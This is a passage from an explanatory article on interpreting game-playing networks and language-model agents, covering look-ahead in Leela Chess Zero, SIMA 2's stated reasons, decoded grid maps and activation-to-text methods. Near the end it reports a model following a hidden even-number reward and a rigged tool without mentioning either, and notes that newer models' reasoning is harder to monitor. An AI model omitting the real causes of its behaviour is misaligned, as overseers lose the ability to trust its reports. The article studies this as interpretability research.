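At around the same time, Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed the original AlphaZero, a larger network, for human chess concepts and found that it encoded many of them. Lovering and colleagues noticed a similarity between the two games. In Hex, patterns that could win immediately were easiest to decode in the last layers, and those useful only later in the game in the middle layers. In chess, the later layers best represented whether a king was in check, while earlier layers represented the balance of material. McGrath and colleagues did not pair their probes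 with positions that required each concept.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine built on AlphaZero's design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed Leela's tree search and asked whether the policy network looks ahead by itself. Without search, the network still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

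The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. Like the Sokoban agent's memory, it has separate activations for every square of the board. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 weights, called attention entries, that determine how much each square receives from every other. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

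The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. They kept the roughly 22,500 that the network solved and a smaller version of Leela did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

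Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell. The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

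The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's landing square in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square in the late layers. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and these two landing squares, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

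One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. The researchers set the attention entry connecting these two squares to zero and left the head's other 4,095 entries unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, far more than removing all the other entries together did.

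They also found heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. Blocking such heads from carrying information away from the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. The same change to heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests the network uses these heads to work out what the piece would do after its future move.

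Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move. If h_y is the vector of activations at square y and h_f is the vector at the first move's landing square, the probe gives square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_f),

where U and V are learned matrices, and chooses the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same form finds where the piece comes from. They identified the third move with 92% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network, the probe for the landing square was right only 15% of the time.

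The patching and attention experiments show that the network also uses this information. But the puzzles are a special sample. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or that it compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), a later study of the same network, reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences, though this varies greatly from position to position.

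### Solutions that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not say what happens to look-ahead when the network gets a puzzle wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied what they call "forgotten puzzles", which Leela seemed to solve in a middle layer but got wrong in its final output.

An adapted version of the logit lens, a method from research on language models, shows which move the network favours after a given layer. It sets everything that the later layers would add to zero, keeps the rescaling steps that the output stage requires, and passes the activations of all 64 squares to the network's own policy output. This produces a full set of move probabilities for that layer. Unlike a probe, this readout has no trained parameters of its own, so it cannot learn to solve the puzzle.

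The researchers checked the readouts by having them play a chess tournament against each other, with each always choosing its most probable move. The readout after layer 0, the first layer, was rated 609, compared with 1,117 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13. The full network, which ends with layer 14, was rated 2,268. The intermediate readouts therefore give sensible preferences, but those from the middle layers play far worse than the full network.

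They then applied Jenner and colleagues' selection criteria to puzzles that the network had forgotten, and kept only those where, after the correct first move, the network gave each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50%. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. The ratio shows that forgetting is common among hard puzzles, but not how common it is in ordinary games.

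In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen with a capture on f1 that gives check. The table gives the percentage probability of each of five moves as the position passes through the network.

| Move | Before layer 0 | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (correct) | 0.5 | 45.7 | 66.5 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
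| Queen takes h2 | 0.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 13.3 |

The correct move is already the most probable move after the first layer, but this is weak evidence that the network has solved the position, because nearly all the probability at that stage goes to four queen captures, three of which lose. Layer 12 provides stronger evidence, since the probability of the correct capture rises to 88% there while that of the capture on h2 falls sharply. This layer also contains the attention head that carries information back from the third move. The last two layers then shift the probability to quiet retreats, and the network plays the queen to c8, which loses.

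Setting that head's single entry to zero in this position reduced the final probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore still raised the move's probability in the final output, but not enough for the network to choose it.

### Whether look-ahead had failed

An early layer can find the right move by luck. Early layers favour captures, and the correct move is a capture in 77.9% of the forgotten puzzles, so some "forgotten" solutions may have involved no look-ahead. The researchers answered this objection in two ways.

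In 63.4% of the puzzles where the network favoured the correct move at an earlier step but did not output it, that move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, and only the final processing step before the output displaced it.

They then repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching produced the same sequence of important squares. Removing the single attention entry again cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% of them it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 entries. The probe found the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

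Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally in these positions. The mechanism operates in many of them, but its measured effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. They attribute this to the correct move's low probability, which has less room to fall. Averages over the whole set also cannot show that look-ahead produced the solution in every puzzle. The most direct test used puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the favourite after layer 13. Removing the one entry displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them.

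### A preference for safe moves

In 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, the player gives up material along the way, and in 76.9% the first move gives check. In 68.3%, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. These patterns suggested to the researchers that the late layers contain a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

To measure such preferences, they used the hand-written scoring terms of an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as the safety of the player's king or the threats made by the opponent. If π(m) is the probability that a layer's readout gives to move m, its preference for a term c is

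Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(now)], summed over all legal moves m.

Suppose a layer assigns probability 0.7 to a quiet move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to a sacrifice that reduces it by 40. The layer's preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2. The network's early and middle layers put more weight on attacking the opponent's king and creating threats. Its late layers put increasing weight on protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

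The researchers then tried to weaken this preference. They calculated which change to the activations would most increase how strongly the final output favoured a given term, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and added or subtracted the average while the network processed a puzzle. The best version, applied at layer 13 just before the solutions usually disappeared, reduced the network's response to the opponent's threats. It recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the setting. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

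On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made the network solve 519 that it had missed and fail 129 that it had solved. The network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where the readout had shown no correct answer for the change to uncover. Making the network bolder helps with puzzles in general because the right move is often a sacrifice. The 71.7% is therefore good evidence that cautious preferences contribute to the errors, but it does not measure how often they overrode a solution that look-ahead had found. The researchers also do not know how the network implements these preferences. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one network.

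Sandmann and colleagues checked whether training would have favoured the network's wrong moves by running the training tree search on each forgotten puzzle. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play the solution. The puzzles are probably unlike the positions it was trained on, where cautious play usually worked.

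With enough search, the complete engine also solves the forgotten puzzles, so someone watching it play would rarely notice the policy network's error. Similarly, someone watching the Hex agent would not notice how little its network had learned halfway through training. By contrast, KataGo's blind spot for ring-shaped groups in Go persisted even with millions of visits.

### Which outputs count as behaviour

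The network's value output complicates the claim that its behaviour hides the solution. The researchers entered the position after the correct move and the position after the network's own choice. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output showed a higher chance of winning after the correct move. In the example above, it gave Black a 99.8% chance after the queen takes on f1 and 0.3% after the queen goes to c8.

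Someone who can query the network without limit could discover this preference without looking at activations, but seeing only its moves would not be enough. The comparison requires entering new positions, which amounts to searching one move ahead for the network. For the puzzle position itself, the value output gave Black a 1.4% chance of winning, so it was as wrong as the move. The value comparison shows that the network can recognise the winning position once it is on the board, but only the layer readouts and the interventions indicate that it had already found the move leading there.

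A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network failed to find the right one. The network may have represented the solution and used it in its calculations, but given more weight to something else. The viewers relied on this kind of evidence when they inferred from AlphaStar's mistakes that it lacked a representation of the situation.

Inferring behaviour from internal representations is equally unsafe. A researcher who had found working look-ahead in the chess example and decoded the mating move might well have predicted that the network would sacrifice its queen. That prediction would have been wrong, because look-ahead is only one influence on the network's output. Similarly, even if someone proved that OpenAI Five's memory contained a plan to attack a tower, they would still have to show that the plan determined the agent's actions.

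In chess, an engine can establish the correct move, so researchers can easily recognise when a network finds that move in a middle layer but plays a worse one. In StarCraft II, the best action is usually unknown. If a middle layer ranked one attack highest and the network chose another, researchers would not know whether the later layers had improved the choice or made it worse.

### Tracing a missed checkmate

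Sandmann and colleagues had to choose the terms that stood for caution. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to find the relevant parts of a newer Leela network without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a substitute for each part of each layer to reproduce the original's output as closely as possible. Each substitute has many units, called features, but only a few may be active on any square, which tends to give each feature a narrower meaning than an ordinary neuron has. Three chess players rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how consistently individual features and neurons responded to one kind of situation. Features from the feed-forward parts averaged 4.15 and ordinary neurons 2.05.

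To explain a move, the researchers remove each active feature, one at a time, and record how much the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and connect two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one. They call the resulting network of causes a "reasoning pathway".

In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen and Black's rook on f7 does not defend h7. The network ranked this move second, at 28.8%, behind a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8%.

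The pathway contained features for both facts, and intervening on them made the mate less likely. Three features carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking that information reduced the probability of the mate to 23.4%, and a stronger intervention against all three features reduced it to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied it onto h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. As in the forgotten puzzles, the network had represented important reasons for the winning move but still ranked another move higher.

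The explanation of why the network did not play the mate is less convincing. Removing White's pawn on g2, which the mate does not depend on, raised the probability of the mate to 91.7%, and removing the feature that detects a white pawn on g2 raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues infer that the network overvalues defensive considerations involving this pawn. But that feature is in the first layer, so removing it is almost the same as removing the pawn from the board, which anyone able to query the network could have done.

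The later steps in the proposed explanation had much smaller effects. For example, one proposed step is that the pawn influences a feature for queen exchanges, but changing that feature directly raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points. The pawn clearly matters, but how it leads the network to the wrong move remains mostly unexplained.

The researchers also compared the pathways behind the network's top two moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either set. This overlap averaged 7%, and fell to 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Different moves seem to depend on largely separate computations that run in parallel, which may help explain how a network can contain strong support for one move and still play another.

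Labelling the features remains difficult. The researchers wrote rules for selected features and checked how well each rule matched its feature's activity. One feature was labelled as representing checkmate threats by the enemy queen. Such a threat was present 67% of the time when the feature was active, but the feature was active for only 10% of such threats. The researchers think that some features may represent narrower situations than their labels suggest. Other features have no clear meaning, and language models could not label them reliably. The detailed pathways come from a handful of positions in one network, so they show how it reached particular decisions, but not how often it misses a mate for similar reasons.

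## Language-model players: stated reasons, actions and decoded maps

Unlike AlphaStar and Leela, a game agent built on a language model can explain a move, because it writes text as well as choosing actions. In the detector example, someone could ask such an agent why it built detectors at minute six.

Reading the answer would still be behavioural analysis, since it doesn't examine the agent's internal states, and two agents can give the same answer for different reasons. Agent B, which relies on the clock, might well say that the enemy could have cloaked units, because people who write about StarCraft give that reason for building detectors.

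The timing of an agent's stated reasons also matters. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. Stated reasons can therefore influence a move only if the agent writes them before moving. Even then, they may have no influence if the model selects the move while processing the position and then writes a justification.

### SIMA 2

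Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 to carry out instructions in 3D video games. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the agent trained on seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim, and three research environments. It also played games it had not trained on, such as Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA.

The agent is a version of the language model Gemini Flash-Lite. It receives video frames and an instruction, but not the game's internal state, and writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write dialogue for the user and "internal reasoning", which stays in its input for later steps. In one demonstration, a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato. It wrote in its internal reasoning that the target was the red house down the street, and then went there.

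Most of the training data came from recordings of human players, which did not include their reasoning. The SIMA Team therefore took a fairly small number of good recordings and had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and dialogue that fitted the scene and the player's actions. From these examples, SIMA 2 learned to write plausible reasons for actions without seeing the players' real reasons. Later reinforcement learning rewarded it mainly for completing tasks and correctly answering questions about the scene. These rewards favour useful reasoning, whether or not it accurately describes how the network chose an action.

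The evaluations of SIMA 2 measured task success using the game's internal state, on-screen text, or ratings from five people per video. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players in the games it had trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. None of these measures compares SIMA 2's reasoning text with what its network computed.

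This would be easy to test because the reasoning is part of the agent's input. Researchers could change "red house" to "blue house" in the text and see where the agent goes. If it still went to the red house, the sentence would have described the choice without guiding it.

The text is better evidence in another set-up, where Gemini Pro received the recent video at intervals, gave SIMA 2 instructions and wrote a summary for its own next turn. That summary was its only record of anything before the recent video, so part of its situation model was readable, unlike AlphaStar's memory. A reader still could not tell which parts of the summary affected the next instruction.

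### What stated reasons reveal and omit

Unlike a probe, a written reason may mention a threat that no researcher had considered. It can also suggest a test. If an agent writes that it is building detectors because the enemy has gathered a lot of gas, a researcher can remove the gas from the scouting report and see whether the agent still builds them.

Language models also seem to have some access to their own internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that they can sometimes report the content of a vector researchers added to their activations, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

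The same paper describes cases where a model's responses omit a cause of its behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number, and its responses never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number, which showed that the line caused the even answers.

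In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An analysis of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on that answer more than on the tool.

Stated reasons can also be invented. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model with 14 billion parameters to explain chess positions and choose moves. Before reinforcement learning, the model often declared checkmate where there was none and gave explanations that did not describe the board. These explanations were very similar to each other, averaging 0.68 on a measure of text similarity, compared with 0.27 for explanations of real moves in the same fixed layout. On two unrelated boards, the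 model gave almost the same account of a rook trapping the king, changing little except the rook's square.

Kshirsagar also trained the model to replace part of its written reasoning with four "silent thoughts", which are activations fed back into the model without being converted into words. Before reinforcement learning, 48% of the model's moves were legal, whether it used these thoughts or random vectors of the same size. After reinforcement learning, switching to random vectors changed the share only from 58% to 60%. The content of the thoughts evidently mattered little for playing legally. But the model found the best move only about as often as a player choosing legal moves at random, so the experiment cannot show whether the content would matter for a stronger player.

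### A grid-world player and its decoded map

An agent that makes a bad move may have stopped pursuing its goal or misread the situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, citing the limits proved by Bellot and colleagues as one reason to look beyond behaviour. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI. It received a grid of walls and open squares as text, reasoned in writing, and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The whole grid was visible because even leading models played poorly when part of it was hidden, which made a lack of skill hard to distinguish from the lack of a goal.

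The behavioural tests used grids from 7 to 15 squares wide with six wall densities. The agent made fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. Therefore, unlike the CoinRun agents, this agent was not relying on a habit of moving in one direction.

Another test added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

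To decode what they call a "cognitive map", the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map. In grids 11 squares wide, a nonlinear probe correctly labelled roughly 70% of squares, and 75.7% at best, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred, with several squares near the true position labelled as the agent or the goal, and they often missed walls. Even in the largest grids, the probe's best guesses for the agent's and goal's positions were each less than two steps off on average.

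The decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model wrote its reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing the surroundings to choosing the next move. This fits the results of another probe, which decoded up to ten future moves at once and predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. The evidence for longer plans was weak. Even the best version of this probe predicted the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

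The written reasoning does seem to have affected the choice of move. Repeated attempts on the same grid could produce different moves, but once the reasoning was complete, the model gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, so the move was evidently fixed while the model was writing.

The researchers then worked out the optimal moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

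| Density of walls | Moves optimal in the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Real mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (a maze without loops) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the apparent mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

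That conclusion depends on the agent having used the decoded map, which there is reason to doubt. Across all grid sizes, 86.9% of its moves were optimal in the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map, so the real grid predicted its play better. The researchers attribute this gap to reducing a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, more moves were optimal on the decoded map than in the real grid, but extra candidates also make it easier for a move to count as optimal.

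Some of the matches may also be coincidences. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so even on an unrelated map, many of the wrong moves would count as correct. This could help explain why the map accounted for the most mistakes in the emptier grids. Scoring each mistake against a map decoded from a different attempt would show how many matches to expect by chance.

The model could also reread the exact grid in its prompt. When the researchers patched single layers at the positions where the probes had read the map, the agent's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid's own tokens or just before the answer. The blurred map may therefore have been a by-product of reading the prompt. As with the poker transformer, a nonlinear probe may also have computed part of the map it appeared to find.

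### What training on tic-tac-toe changed

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (October 2026), Nagar and Tan asked what language models learn when reinforcement learning improves their play. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to write out reasoning and then give the best move in tic-tac-toe, a game small enough for a program to solve every position. The trained models found a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and the training. The untrained models found one in 0.4% to 8.0%, even when the researchers forced them to use the same answer format.

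The behavioural tests suggested that this skill was narrow. Rotating a board also rotates its best move, but the models chose corresponding moves on the original and rotated boards only about 57% of the time. The best model's accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when it received the board as a drawn grid instead of a description in words.

Even before training, probes of the activations could perfectly identify whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. Probes for the strategic situation, such as having to block a line, scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for which boards were rotations or reflections of each other scored 0.69. Neither score improved with training, but the stage of the game became a much more prominent pattern in the middle layers. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to make better use of information already in the prompt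 and did not develop new strategic concepts.

They also took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board's run into the other's. When they copied activations at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. Copying at earlier layers had no effect, so the final choice depended on the late layers rather than on the middle-layer pattern that training had made prominent.

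Nagar and Tan give good evidence of pattern exploitation in the activations they probed, but those came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They acknowledge that they would have missed anything the model worked out only while writing. A model might first represent the need to block a column when it writes about blocking it, so researchers should also probe activations throughout the reasoning text.

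### Why play must continue after an intervention

In a game with several players, changing one agent's activations can change what the others do. Suppose two agents have cooperated for five rounds, and an intervention makes one of them defect in round six. If researchers only replay the recorded game, the other agent still cooperates in round seven. If the game continued from the defection, that agent might retaliate, and the first agent would then have to respond. The replay measures the intervention's immediate effect, but researchers have to generate new rounds after the defection to measure its full effect.

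In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026), Lorè, Zhu and Heydari had pairs of language models play ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When the models could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, the share of rounds in which a player changed its action fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, averaged over all models and games.

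To find an internal cause, the researchers compared a model's activations after messages that stressed mutual benefit with those after messages that put the sender first. The average difference, scaled to length 1, gave a direction d. At every choice of action in newly generated games, they removed the part of the activations h that lay along it:

h′ = h − (h · d) d.

For example, if h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then h · d is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d.

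Doing this at layer 22 of the model Qwen raised its rate of switching in the prisoner's dilemma from 6% to 70%. Random choice cannot explain this rate, because a player that cooperates with a fixed probability p, independently in each round, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Qwen's individual choices also remained confident. The intervention had made it alternate between actions rather than simply choose more noisily.

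Qwen's play therefore depended on something that lay along this direction. It is less clear what that was, because the two kinds of message differed in both their tone and the action they favoured. Lorè and colleagues also did not remove random directions for comparison in the regenerated games, so damage to the network could explain some of the effect.

The same problem would arise in StarCraft II. If researchers raised an agent's decoded estimate that cloaked units exist, its next few actions might show whether it became more likely to build detectors. But the opponent could scout those detectors and abandon its cloaked attack, and the recorded match would then no longer predict what happens. The Sokoban experiments avoided this problem because the game has no opponent.

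### Translating activations into text

Instead of asking a model for its reasons, researchers can try to translate its activations into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers score as

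1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance of the vectors from their average).

Guessing the average vector every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers encouraged readable descriptions by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalising large departures from that starting point. The descriptions still contained many false statements about the model's input text, and the rate of these errors stayed roughly constant during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

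These checks cover only claims about the text, which a reader can verify. Claims about what the model believes or intends are harder to test, but researchers can do so by editing a description and converting it back into activations. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, the descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change. In another experiment, they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the edit worked about half the time. The descriptions had therefore captured something that influenced the output, though not always completely.

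The method could be useful for game agents built on language models. If a description indicated that the agent expected an army in the north, researchers could change "north" to "south" and see where the agent sent its scouts. The method does not transfer directly to AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, because the module that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under study, and those agents' networks cannot generate text.

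Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, give shorter readings. Like the logit lens used on Leela, the Jacobian lens shows which concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. It estimates how changes at that layer affect the output, averaged over many positions in many texts. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* an improved version that discards groups of activations with noisy estimates. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

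Such tools matter more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from explaining networks completely to research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey thinks the concern that written reasoning will reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.
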